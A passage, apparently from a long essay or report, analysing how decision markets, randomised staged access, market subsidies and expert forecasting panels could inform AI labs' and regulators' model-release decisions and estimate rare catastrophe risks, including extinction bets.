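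People are more used to buying contracts than to submitting forecasts for a score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that contracts can provide the same incentives if each winning contract pays $1 divided by the chance of the chosen option. If the chance of release is 5%, a release contract might cost 10 cents and pay $20 if the lab releases the model and an incident follows. The buyer gets no refund if the lab holds the model. With a 10% chance of an incident after release, the contract pays once in 200 times, for an average of 10 cents. The price still reflects the risk, but the contract is now more like a lottery ticket. If the final prices determine the chance of each option, buyers also don't know the size of the prize in advance.

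Another approach avoids choosing at random by settling forecasts on something other than the outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) has the decision maker keep a piece of evidence about one of the options private. Forecasters predict that evidence, and the decision maker pays them according to their accuracy. The payment doesn't depend on the decision, so the decision maker can always take the best option.

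An outside tester's sealed verdict on the model could serve as this evidence, as long as the tester revealed it whatever the AI lab decided. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, learning programs chose between two options using clues that were right two-thirds of the time, and they did almost as well as an ideal reasoner who had every clue. A real safety test is useful as a proxy only if it detects the danger that matters, because traders who knew of a danger the test would miss would have no reason to reveal it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) looks for a different solution, in competition between forecasters. That may suit Abaluck's AI evaluators better than an open market, because a regulator controls how many evaluators there are and how each is rewarded.

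### The refund exploit

Refunds also let a rich trader block a decision at almost no cost, as readers of a 2017 proposal by the AI researcher Abram Demski discussed. The trader bets heavily that a policy will turn out badly. The price then makes the policy look bad, so nobody tries it. The market is cancelled, and the trader gets the money back and can do the same to the next policy. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this "ex-post costless manipulation", because bets in a cancelled market have no financial effect.

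Suppose the real risks are 6% with a release and 4% without, and the lab will hold back the model if the gap between the two market prices exceeds five cents. A competitor buys 100,000 release contracts at an average of 13 cents, which drives the price to 20 cents. The lab holds back the model, so the release trades are cancelled and the competitor gets its $13,000 back.

Other traders could stop this by selling release contracts until the price fell below 9 cents. The lab would then release the model, and the competitor would lose about $7,000 on average. But the sellers profit only if they push the price far enough. If they run out of money after bringing it down from 20 cents to 12, the lab still holds back the model and they earn nothing, even though they were right. In an ordinary market, each seller would expect to profit whether or not the others sold too.

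A small chance of a release regardless of the price puts the competitor's money at risk again, but if that chance is 5%, the expected loss is only $350. If the operator also multiplies gains and losses by 20, as the honest scoring rule requires, the expected loss returns to $7,000.

One of Demski's readers suggested letting people put money behind policies instead of predictions. The operator would choose each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it, and take money from the chosen policy's backers according to how badly it turned out. Nobody could then block a policy for free. But if 30% of the money backed a release, the model would have a 30% chance of being released even if most traders thought it was dangerous. The reader admits that backing a policy would also be risky, even for someone who knew exactly what would happen.

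### Two ways to choose at random

Choosing at random can also remove the selection bias, because the result of a coin flip is unrelated to the model or the economy. How well this works depends on which bets count.

The simplest design is a random override with ordinary bets. The decision maker usually follows the price but settles a few cases by flipping a coin, and bets on the chosen option count in either case. Traders then have to price a mixture of ordinary and random decisions. At an override rate of 5%, the chance that the market approves the bull in good times drops only from 80% to 78.5%. If nothing else about the example changes, the results are:

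| Share of decisions made by coin flip | Effect of the bull shown by the prices |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.20 |
| 5% | +0.185 |
| 50% | +0.05 |
| 67% | about 0 |
| 100% | −0.10 |

The prices favour the statue unless at least two-thirds of the decisions are made at random. They reflect its real effect only when all the decisions are random, and then the market is no longer used to decide anything.

The alternative is to count bets only when chance made the decision. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a way to do this with two dice. If both show a one, the decision maker flips a coin to choose between the options. Traders bet on what will happen if the dice show a double one and the coin selects a particular option, and the operator cancels their bets after any other roll. In the sound-or-flawed example, these contracts should trade at the causal figures, 11.8% for a release and 5.7% for a hold.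 The decision maker can then use these prices to choose after any of the other 35 of the 36 possible rolls.

### Manipulation and locked capital

The Bronze Bull essay objects that this second design sells decisions to the highest bidder. In its example, two firms compete for a government contract. Officials leave 1% of awards to a coin flip, and bets count only in those cases. In the other 99%, the officials give the contract to the firm with the better price 80% of the time. The worse firm, called Pork, Inc., props up its own price. Pork wins the contract in 0.99 × 80% = 79.2% of cases, but its bets count only when chance picks Pork, which happens in 0.5%. If the contract is worth *B* and Pork would lose *L* when its bets count, Pork's expected gain is

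0.792 × *B* − 0.005 × *L*

Pork gains overall as long as *L* is less than about 158 times *B*. A lab that expected to earn $10 million from a release could therefore risk losing almost $1.6 billion in the market. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the manipulation works and that the lab would otherwise have no chance of a release.

Honest traders have little reason to resist manipulation. Suppose an outsider puts up $1,000 for a year and expects to make $500 if the bet counts. If there is a 0.5% chance that it counts, the expected profit is $2.50. The same money would earn $40 in a bank at 4% interest.

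In a discussion of the essay, a reader proposed a remedy called lottery collateral. A provider sells claims that pay $1 only if chance picks the branch being bet on. With a 0.5% chance, each claim should cost about half a cent, so the outsider could spend $5 on claims that would pay $1,000 and use them as the stake. The claims pay out and cover the bet in full if the bet counts, and the outsider loses only the $5 if it doesn't. The outsider now expects to make $2.50 on $5, and the missed interest is 20 cents.

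The provider wouldn't need much money in reserve either. It could number 200 branches in different markets from 1 to 200 and draw one number for all of them. It would collect $5 for each branch, or $1,000 in total, and pay $1,000 to the holder of the branch whose number was drawn.

The essay objected to a different idea, letting people bet without putting up any money, because traders who might never have to pay have little reason to be careful. Lottery collateral avoids that problem, since real money backs every bet that counts. It is much like the contracts that Wang and Pfeiffer designed, with a small payment in advance and a large payout in a rare case. But a manipulator can buy the same cheap collateral, so the remedy makes opposing Pork affordable without making manipulation any less worthwhile for Pork.

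The essay overstates the problem when it concludes that no payout structure can both reveal causal effects and let people act on them. If bets count only when the decision is made by coin flip, what officials do in all other cases doesn't affect what a bet pays. The result from Chen and colleagues implies that traders with no outside interest in the decision still do best by estimating the causal effect. The objection about traders who do have an outside interest still holds, and a frontier release would attract many of them.

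### Random holds and random releases

*Decision Selection Bias* notes that randomly cancelling a planned change is much easier than randomly making an unwanted one. It suggests rejecting, at random, about 5% of the proposals the market would otherwise have accepted. A lab would draw lots in public after each decision to release a model, with a one-in-twenty chance of holding it back.

A reader asked whether the market would need a separate condition for random decisions, and the sound-or-flawed example suggests that it would. Of the 6,900 models that the lab wants to release, the draw would hold back 345. If these went into the same hold branch as the 3,100 that the lab rejected, the hold price would fall only from 10.0% to 9.3%. With a separate branch, the correct prices would be:

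| Branch | Correct price |
|---|---|
| The lab releases the model | 6.3% |
| The lab rejects the model | 10.0% |
| The lab approves the model, but the draw holds it back | 3.8% |

The comparison between 6.3% and 3.8% is fair because chance alone decided which models fell into each group. Releasing the models that this lab approves adds 2.5 percentage points of risk. A regulator could use that figure to judge whether the lab's releases were acceptable, but the ordinary prices don't show it.

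The release price remains biased as a guide to any model the lab might build. The figure for an average model is 11.8%. Random holds don't reveal this figure because they never cause a rejected model to be released. They also can't show what would happen if the lab relaxed its screening. *Decision Selection Bias* acknowledges this gap.

Filling the gap would require the lab to release some rejected models at random. In the example, 77% of rejected models are flawed, and releasing them would carry a 24.1% risk of an incident, compared with 10.0% for holding them. No responsible board would use a random draw to release a model it had just judged unsafe, especially if an incident could kill thousands of people. Chen and colleagues recognise the difficulty even for the manager hiring a developer. They write that deliberately risking the slower candidate is "simply not credible behavior", and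 they think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them in practice. Promising random releases won't correct the price if traders don't believe the lab would go through with them.

A rule that included random releases would also be easy to exploit. If each rejected model had a 5% chance of release, a lab could submit 20 slightly different versions and have a 64% chance of getting at least one released. The Bronze Bull essay predicts that political fights would shift to who gets to enter the lottery.

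The effect of a random rejection also depends on how the proposal is worded. Randomly rejecting a proposal to release a model holds the model back, but randomly rejecting a proposal to pause a model already on sale leaves a possibly dangerous model in use. The rule should therefore specify that chance can impose only the more cautious option.

A random hold makes customers wait for a useful model, and the lab loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. The hold may also delay a safer model that would replace a worse one. It has to last as long as the contract's outcome period, which is six months in the Alder draft. The lab would want to avoid the draw whenever a launch was important, so a regulator or an outside trustee would have to run it.

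Even then, the separate branch would rarely count. The lab approves 69% of its models and the draw holds back 5% of those, so traders in that branch would get a refund more than 96% of the time. They would need lottery collateral or larger payouts to make careful research worthwhile. A lab that released four models a year would wait five years, on average, for one random hold.

### Randomised staged access

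A lab can learn about some harms much faster by choosing at random who gets a model first. It might give access to one million customers who have signed up and ask another million to wait a month. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in what happens to them afterwards is probably due to the model.

Suppose 300 customers with access and 200 without it lose important files during the month. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 22 between groups of this size, so a difference of 100 is strong evidence that the model caused the extra losses. The same method could measure fraud against users, dangerous medical advice or unauthorised purchases by an AI agent. Google's limited launch of Gemini 4 Argon would not allow this comparison, because the vetted cybersecurity experts who got access differ from everyone else in ways that could affect the result.

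This also makes for a much better contract. People could bet on the difference between the groups, and the operator would never have to cancel the bets, because both groups exist. The bets would settle within a month or two. The market would be most useful before the trial, when the lab was deciding whether to start it or how many people to include, because afterwards the board could read the results.

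Some harms affect people who don't use the model. An agent that deletes a shared folder hurts colleagues who are still on the waiting list, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The lab can reduce this effect by assigning access to whole companies instead of individuals, but it then has fewer independent units to compare and needs a larger trial to detect the same difference.

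That solution doesn't work for harms that spread across the world. If one customer uses the model to make a pathogen, the epidemic will reach people in both groups. A cyberattack on a power grid cuts off everyone in the region, whether or not they have an account. The comparison would show no difference between the groups, even though the model caused the harm.

Such events are also too rare for a small trial to detect. If a full release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, and the risk were proportional to the number of users and the length of access, giving 1% of users access for a month would carry a risk of about 1 in 120,000. A month without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the full release was safe. The real risk during the trial could be much higher, because people who want to misuse the model would try hardest to get in early, and one account might be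 enough.

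## Getting informative prices on rare catastrophes

A short trial can't measure a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, so a board that wants a figure has to ask people to forecast it. Market prices are least reliable for risks this small, because anyone who thinks the risk is overpriced has to tie up a lot of money to earn very little, and anyone who studies it closely can expect only a small reward.

### Why small risks are overpriced

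In early 2025, traders on Polymarket put the chance that Jesus Christ would return that year at 3%. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025), a trader could make over $13,000 by betting against it, but would have to tie up more than $1 million until the end of the year. That return of about 1% was less than US government bonds paid, so people who found the price absurd had no financial reason to correct it.

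The same arithmetic puts a floor under prices in a release market. Suppose everyone knows that the true risk of an incident is zero. The chance of a release is *q*, a safe account pays interest at a rate *r*, and the exchange pays none. A trader who sells a contract at price *p* puts up 1 − *p* for a year. If the lab releases the model, the trader keeps *p*. If the lab holds it back, the trader gets the stake back and earns nothing. The expected gain is *q* × *p*, while the safe account would have paid *r* × (1 − *p*). Selling is worthwhile only if

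*q* × *p* > *r* × (1 − *p*)

which rearranges to

*p* > *r* / (*q* + *r*)

With interest at 4%, the floor is 0.04 / 1.04, or 3.8%, when a release is certain, and 0.04 / 0.54, or 7.4%, when the chance of a release is one half. The price may start out lower, but nobody gains by pushing it below the floor, even though the event is impossible.

Prices that are too low are much easier to correct, because a buyer stakes only the price. Someone who pays 1 cent for a contract gives up 0.04 cents of interest, while the seller on the other side puts up 99 cents and gives up almost 4. If the true risk is *t*, buyers gain by raising any price below *qt* / (*q* + *r*), and sellers gain by lowering any price above (*qt* + *r*) / (*q* + *r*). Between those two limits, neither side has a reason to trade:

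| True risk | Prices nobody gains by correcting, if a release is certain | The same, if the chance of a release is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 3.8% | 0% to 7.4% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% to 4.1% | 0.3% to 7.7% |
| 1.5% | 1.4% to 5.3% | 1.4% to 8.8% |
| 10% | 9.6% to 13.5% | 9.3% to 16.7% |

A price of 4 cents is therefore compatible with a true risk of either 0.3% or 1.5%. The error is proportionally smaller when the true risk is 10%, which is a reason to write contracts on fairly common incidents.

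The floor can also distort the comparison between the two branches. If a release is 90% likely, the floor is 4.3% in the release branch and 28.6% in the hold branch, where sellers will probably earn nothing. Holding the model could then look far more dangerous than releasing it, only because few people want to sell hold contracts. The operator can prevent most of this by refunding the losing branch promptly. In the Alder draft, everyone knows by 7 March 2027 which branch counts, and after that only the money in that branch has to wait for the judges, who may take until April 2028. With prompt refunds, the floor is about 4.2% in either branch, whatever the chance of a release.

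Bailey's joint contracts don't remove the floor. At a 50% chance of release and no risk of an incident, buyers will pay at most 50 / 1.04 = 48.08 cents for "release and no incident", and the same for the two hold contracts together. A complete set costs $1, so 3.85 cents is left for "release and incident". The implied risk is again 3.85 / (3.85 + 48.08), or 7.4%.

### How large the error is in practice

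Researchers have found this pattern in real prices. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a 2013 analysis by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before settlement, but further from settlement, contracts on unlikely events were overpriced and contracts on likely ones were underpriced.

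Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated how much of the apparent mispricing of contracts that settle far in the future comes from traders having to wait for their money. They studied Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and didn't later collapse. Holders of such contracts expect to win, so most of the gap between the price and $1 should be compensation for the delay. The three estimates of the average return traders required ranged from 3.1% to 6.9% a year. Adjusting for that return removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for distant contracts to look more mispriced than near ones.

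In principle, a regulator could make the same correction to a price for AI risk. But when the risk is small, a small error in the required return changes the estimate a lot. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if no catastrophe happens within a year costs 95 cents. If traders require a 3.1% return, the implied chance of no catastrophe is 0.95 × 1.031 = 97.9%, which leaves a risk of 2.1%. If they require 6.9%, the required return alone explains the discount, and the implied risk is zero.

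The required return also changes for reasons unrelated to the event. In late October 2024, the price of Kamala Harris winning states such as Kentucky was about 0.3%. It rose to about 1.5% on election day because people who had bet against Harris there needed cash for other bets, according to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*. If a regulator had promised to act when the price of an AI catastrophe passed 1%, the demand for cash during an election could have triggered that action.

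Side bets can have the same effect. In February 2026, traders could bet on whether the price of a contract on Christ returning before 2027 would rise above 5 cents. InGame reports that this side market drew over $665,000, and that people bought the original contract until its price rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 cents. A tripwire for AI risk would give people an obvious threshold for a similar bet.

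### Which exchanges pay interest

An exchange can lower the floor by paying interest on stakes. If it pays a rate *i*, the seller gives up only *r* − *i*, so the floor becomes

(*r* − *i*) / (*q* + *r* − *i*)

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions. If the safe rate is 4%, this lowers the floor from 3.8% to 0.5% when a release is certain, and from 7.4% to 1.0% when the chance of release is 50%.

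| Exchange | Interest on open positions | Who or what qualifies | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.50% | US customers with an average balance of at least $250 | 1 cent |
| Polymarket | 4.00% | Thirteen political markets | 0.1 cents in some markets |
| ForecastEx | 3.14% | Contracts held through Interactive Brokers | 2 cents |

The markets that Polymarket lists as qualifying for interest cover elections, the departure of political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but none is about AI. ForecastEx's interest, which Interactive Brokers calls an incentive coupon, depends on the contract's market value, so a seller of a long shot earns it on nearly the whole stake. These rates can change at any time, so a seller can't be sure of earning interest for a full year.

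The exchanges' minimum prices are a separate obstacle. ForecastEx's contracts cost at least 2 cents, according to Interactive Brokers. Kalshi's cost between 1 and 99 cents, though many now move in tenths of a cent, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Promo Code RATE55 for $55 Bonus in November 2026* (2026). With either minimum, a risk of 0.3% would look the same as one of 0.9%. A sponsor would have to ask the exchange for a lower minimum.

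Maresca tested the effect of paying interest in simulated markets where language models traded. Delaying settlement from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of error, while theory predicted about 6. Paying interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Language models may be more patient and consistent than people, so the direction of the effect is stronger evidence than the small size of the error. Gebele and Matthes also found that near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, which is consistent with interest helping, although the two exchanges differ in other ways.

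### Subsidising an automated market maker

Interest makes it cheaper to hold a position, but it doesn't pay anyone to find out what the risk is. A sponsor can do that by funding an automated market maker. Hanson's version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, always quotes a price and changes it after every trade. If traders hold *y* "yes" contracts and *n* "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is

e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

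The sponsor chooses the liquidity setting, *b*. With a larger *b*, a trader has to buy more contracts to move the price by a given amount. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated market makers, gives the sponsor's loss as *b* × ln(closing price / opening price), using the prices of whichever outcome occurs. A trader who moves the price gains or loses by the same formula.

Suppose *b* is $100,000, the market opens at a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and a trader's research shows that the true risk is 1.5%. The trader buys about 110,900 contracts for $1,010, which brings the price up to 1.5%. If the catastrophe happens, the trader gains $100,000 × ln(1.5 / 0.5), or about $109,900. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $1,010. The expected gain is

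0.015 × $109,900 − 0.985 × $1,010 = about $650

That might pay for a few hours of an expert's time. In a release market with a 50% chance of release, the expected gain is only about $325, because the operator cancels the trade half the time.

The sponsor has to keep far more in reserve. If traders learn that a catastrophe is under way and buy until the price approaches 100%, the sponsor loses $100,000 × ln(1 / 0.005), or about $530,000. If no catastrophe happens, the most it can lose is about $500. The subsidy is cheap on average, but leaving $530,000 idle would forgo $21,200 a year in interest at 4%, so the sponsor needs to keep the reserve somewhere that pays interest.

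Opening the market at 50% would limit the sponsor's loss to *b* × ln 2, or about $69,000. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the general limit as *b* × ln *N* for *N* outcomes that start with equal prices. But almost all of that money would go to whoever first moved the price from 50% to 0.5%, and the sponsor would learn only that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Little of the subsidy is available at low prices. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that the value of the pool behind this kind of market maker is highest at a price of 50% and falls towards zero as the price approaches 0% or 100%. With *b* at $100,000, the pool is worth about $69,300 at 50% and $3,150 at 0.5%. To offer traders an expected profit of $50,000 for correcting the price from 0.5% to 1.5%, a sponsor would need to set *b* at about $7.7 million and be able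 to cover a loss of about $41 million.

A larger subsidy doesn't lower the price floor either. Suppose the price is 1.5% but the true risk is 0.5%. With *b* at $100,000, a trader who corrects the price can expect to earn about $460 but has to put up almost $110,000. That is a return of 0.4%, when a safe account pays 4%. Raising *b* multiplies the reward and the stake by the same factor, so the return stays at 0.4%. The sponsor therefore needs to pay interest on stakes as well as fund the market maker.

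### Sponsoring a market on today's exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket mainly use order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy and sell. A sponsor can pay people to post offers. On Polymarket, anyone can fund these payments for a particular market and set a daily limit, according to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?*. The sponsor earns nothing but knows the full cost in advance. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* contrasts this with seeding a market, where the sponsor posts offers to both buy and sell and may lose money to better-informed traders.

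Kalshi has its own programme, the *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day, but only for moments when there are enough offers on both sides. It is due to end on 1 January 2027. Such programmes are also under closer scrutiny from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges in the US. In August 2026, its staff issued guidance on problems in exchanges' filings for incentive programmes (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*).

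Sponsorship can make a market much deeper within minutes. On 17 February 2026, someone added about $70,000 in rewards to Polymarket's contract on Christ returning before 2027. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compares the order book before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time when a $100,000 "yes" order could go through | 4.3% | 100% |
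| Cost of raising the price by 1 cent | – | 7.8 times as high |
| Cost of lowering the price by 1 cent | – | 12.7 times as high |
| Accounts posting offers | 302 | 639 |

The money made the price harder to move, but not necessarily more accurate. "Yes" contracts still cost about 3 to 4 cents, and the reward rules may help keep the price that high. Under Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, when the price is below 10 cents, people earn rewards only if they post offers on both sides. To earn them, even someone who is certain that an event won't happen has to offer to buy "yes" contracts.

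A sponsor of an AI market would also be paying people to offer trades rather than to do research. People could collect the rewards by quoting prices close to the current one, even if they knew nothing about biosecurity. The hope is that a deeper market attracts experts, because they can place larger bets without moving the price against themselves. A reader of *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* warned that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a deep and confident market that adds no new information.

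An exchange can also create a contract for a single customer. In April 2026, Kalshi did this for an environmental hedge fund that wanted to bet on the price at a California carbon auction, with the trading firm Jump taking the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Completes First Block Trade, Backed by Jump Trading* (2026) puts the trade at six figures. An insurer exposed to AI incidents could ask for a similar contract. However, a single trade would give the price on only one day, and a board would want to see how the price changed as new test results came out.

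### How much people trade on AI risk

Kalshi's contract on a safety pause is probably the closest thing to a market on AI risk at a large exchange. It pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows a price of 13%. By 3 June 2026, people had traded $5,019 on it (ClearMarket, 2026). A contract on Christ returning before 2027 had drawn over $11.5 million by February, about 2,300 times as much.

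Contracts on model releases attract much more trading. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025. One of the ten busy Polymarket events that Pew Research Center (2026) chose to study was on which company would have the best AI model at the end of April. These contracts settle quickly and their outcomes are easy to check, whereas a contract on a rare catastrophe ties up money for a long time and will probably pay nothing.

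Some contracts about AI have little liquidity. Struct's snapshot of Polymarket from late April 2026 listed about $25,000 of liquidity for a contract on Google having the best model at the end of May, and $13,500 for one on the US enacting an AI safety bill in 2026. In July, a contract on whether a US authority would charge an AI with a crime had $7,000 of liquidity and no trades in the previous day, according to Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027*. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* discusses a hypothetical $1 million per question, about 40 times the Google contract's liquidity.

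Light trading like the pause contract's is common. Half of all Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 drew less than $5,817 in trades, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). A few popular markets raise the average to $108,866. A new contract on AI incidents would probably start closer to the lower figure.

People sometimes want to bet on catastrophes. Polymarket's contract on a nuclear detonation drew close to $1 million within hours, before the company removed it, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. A sponsor of a market on AI disasters would need to know that the exchange won't remove the market after bad publicity.

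Play-money markets avoid some of these problems, but they can be even thinner. Only three people had traded on one such market, Mantic's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, which gave a 70% chance that official reports or major news organisations will blame AI for at least that many deaths by then.

### Paying a panel instead

A sponsor can avoid the price floor by paying people for their estimates. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The participants also estimated how the risk would change if AI reached certain levels of ability or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The median expert's answers, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy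 of safeguards*, included:

| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

All four figures are below the 3.8% floor. On an exchange that paid no interest, a one-year contract could trade at 3.5 cents in all four scenarios, and nobody would profit from correcting the price. The price would then not reflect a fivefold increase in risk or most of the benefit of safeguards. The panel could also answer every conditional question without anyone worrying about refunds.

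The experts were much less successful at predicting AI's abilities. Most thought that AI would reach the levels in the study between 2030 and 2040. But results from April 2025, only months after the survey, showed that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team of virologists in a test by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A regulator who looked only at the 0.3% figure would have missed this change, whereas the 1.5% figure remained useful because it was conditional on AI reaching that level.

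In 2026, the institute compared forecasts with the results of an experiment. The non-profit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks:

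| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected the models to help a great deal, and virologists, who know the laboratory work best, were furthest from the result. The superforecasters' lead is less certain than it looks, because the groups were small.

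The experts in 2025 expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test, and the forecasters in 2026 overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, so a regulator can't correct a panel simply by raising or lowering all its estimates. Strong test results may also be a poor guide to what people can do with a model in practice, at least for the models in this trial, though the result is weak evidence about later models.

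Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of the larger risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

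Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, 200 times as high. The choice of participants can therefore matter as much as the evidence. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* warns that people can use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or choosing sympathetic forecasters. A regulator should publish how it chose the panel and show the range of answers as well as the median.

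Panels also lack a market's financial incentives, since most participants get the same fee whether they are right or wrong. Forecasting tournaments are a compromise between the two. Metaculus, for example, offers $30,000 for accurate forecasts of how AI will affect work, plus $5,000 for useful comments, and pays a team of professional forecasters. But organisers can reward accuracy only on questions whose answers become known while people still care about the prize.

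### How long it takes to check a forecast

Suppose two panels estimate the annual risk of a catastrophe, one at 0.3% and the other at 1.5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the lower estimate only slightly, because the chance of that happening is 97% (0.997¹⁰) if the risk is 0.3% and 86% (0.985¹⁰) if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two panels were equally likely to be right should then give the lower estimate a 53% chance. It would take about 240 years without a catastrophe to raise that to 95%.

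A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. If one happened in the first year, the chance that the higher estimate was right would rise from 50% to 83%, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Financial results are no better as a test of skill. A trader who sells contracts at 1 cent when the true risk is 3% a year loses money on average, but has a 74% chance of making a profit every year for a decade. That trader would look successful and might have more money to bet each year, while keeping the price too low.

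Forecasters can show sooner whether their estimates are accurate by answering many questions about rare events. If 100 unrelated events each have a 0.3% chance of happening this year, the chance that none happens is 74%. If each has a 1.5% chance, it is 22%. If the two sets of estimates started out equally likely to be right, a year with none of the events would raise the chance that the lower ones were right to 77%, and three such years would raise it to 97%. This works only if the events are independent. A hundred questions about AI disasters could all depend on whether one new model turned out to be dangerous, so they would provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated questions.

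A record on ForecastBench can't settle the matter either, because its scores barely differ between forecasts this low. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.000009 for a forecast of 0.3% and 0.000225 for one of 1.5%. That difference of about 0.0002 is roughly a hundredth of the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in 2025.

Questions that settle sooner, like those about the laboratory trial, are easier to check, but forecasters who answer them well may not be right about the catastrophe. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial initially put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. After seeing the result, they lowered their estimate to 0.10%. Their estimates are some reason to prefer a lower figure, but these forecasters had shown only that they could predict how novices perform in a laboratory. The risk of an outbreak also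 depends on how many people want to cause one, whether suppliers stop them, and how well governments respond.

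## Settling bets on outcomes that few or none would survive

Estimates of rare disasters take a long time to check, but someone can eventually settle the bets. Extinction is different. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a released model leads to human extinction within five years. Four separate obstacles stand in the way of a useful price:

- Nobody is left to collect.
- Some people survive, but the exchange or the currency doesn't.
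- The exchange pays, but the money is worth little to the winner.
- People who underestimate the risk lose nothing until the disaster happens.

### What a contract on extinction is worth

A "yes" contract on extinction pays only if its owner is dead, so it is worth nothing to a trader who expects no payment, whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 90%. The price of the "no" contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, doesn't reflect the risk either. A trader choosing between that contract and a bank account can ignore extinction, because it would make both worthless. The "yes" price therefore falls to a minimum set by the cost of tying up money, however dangerous the model is.

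For a disaster that some people survive, let *p* be its probability and *s* the chance that the trader lives to collect if it happens. Let *u* be the value of a dollar afterwards, compared with a dollar in normal times. If money kept elsewhere would also be lost whenever the exchange failed to pay, the most a trader should offer for a "yes" contract, ignoring interest, is

*p* × *s* × *u* / (*p* × *s* × *u* + 1 − *p*)

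This equals *p* only if payment is certain and money keeps its value. A trader who sees a 10% risk, with a 20% chance of collecting and a dollar worth half as much afterward, should pay at most 1.1 cents. The price can also overstate the risk. After a milder disaster, someone who has lost their home may need money more than usual. If payment is certain and a dollar is worth twice as much to them, they should pay up to 18 cents for the same 10% risk.

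Tying the stakes to stocks instead of a fixed sum of money helps only a little. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox describes his bet with Hanson on whether the first AI to dominate humans will be derived from emulations of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 is worth by then, and the bet is void if its terms no longer make sense. Using a fund protects the winner against inflation, but not if the stock market no longer exists.

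In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong considers the fourth obstacle the main one, because only people who overestimate the risk lose money before a disaster. Hanson accepts in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* that ordinary financial markets also wouldn't price extinction, since it destroys all assets and investors. A calm stock market after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release won't cause extinction.

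### Paying the pessimist in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan got around the problem of collecting on such a bet by paying first. In January 2017, he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, although he might not be able to collect.

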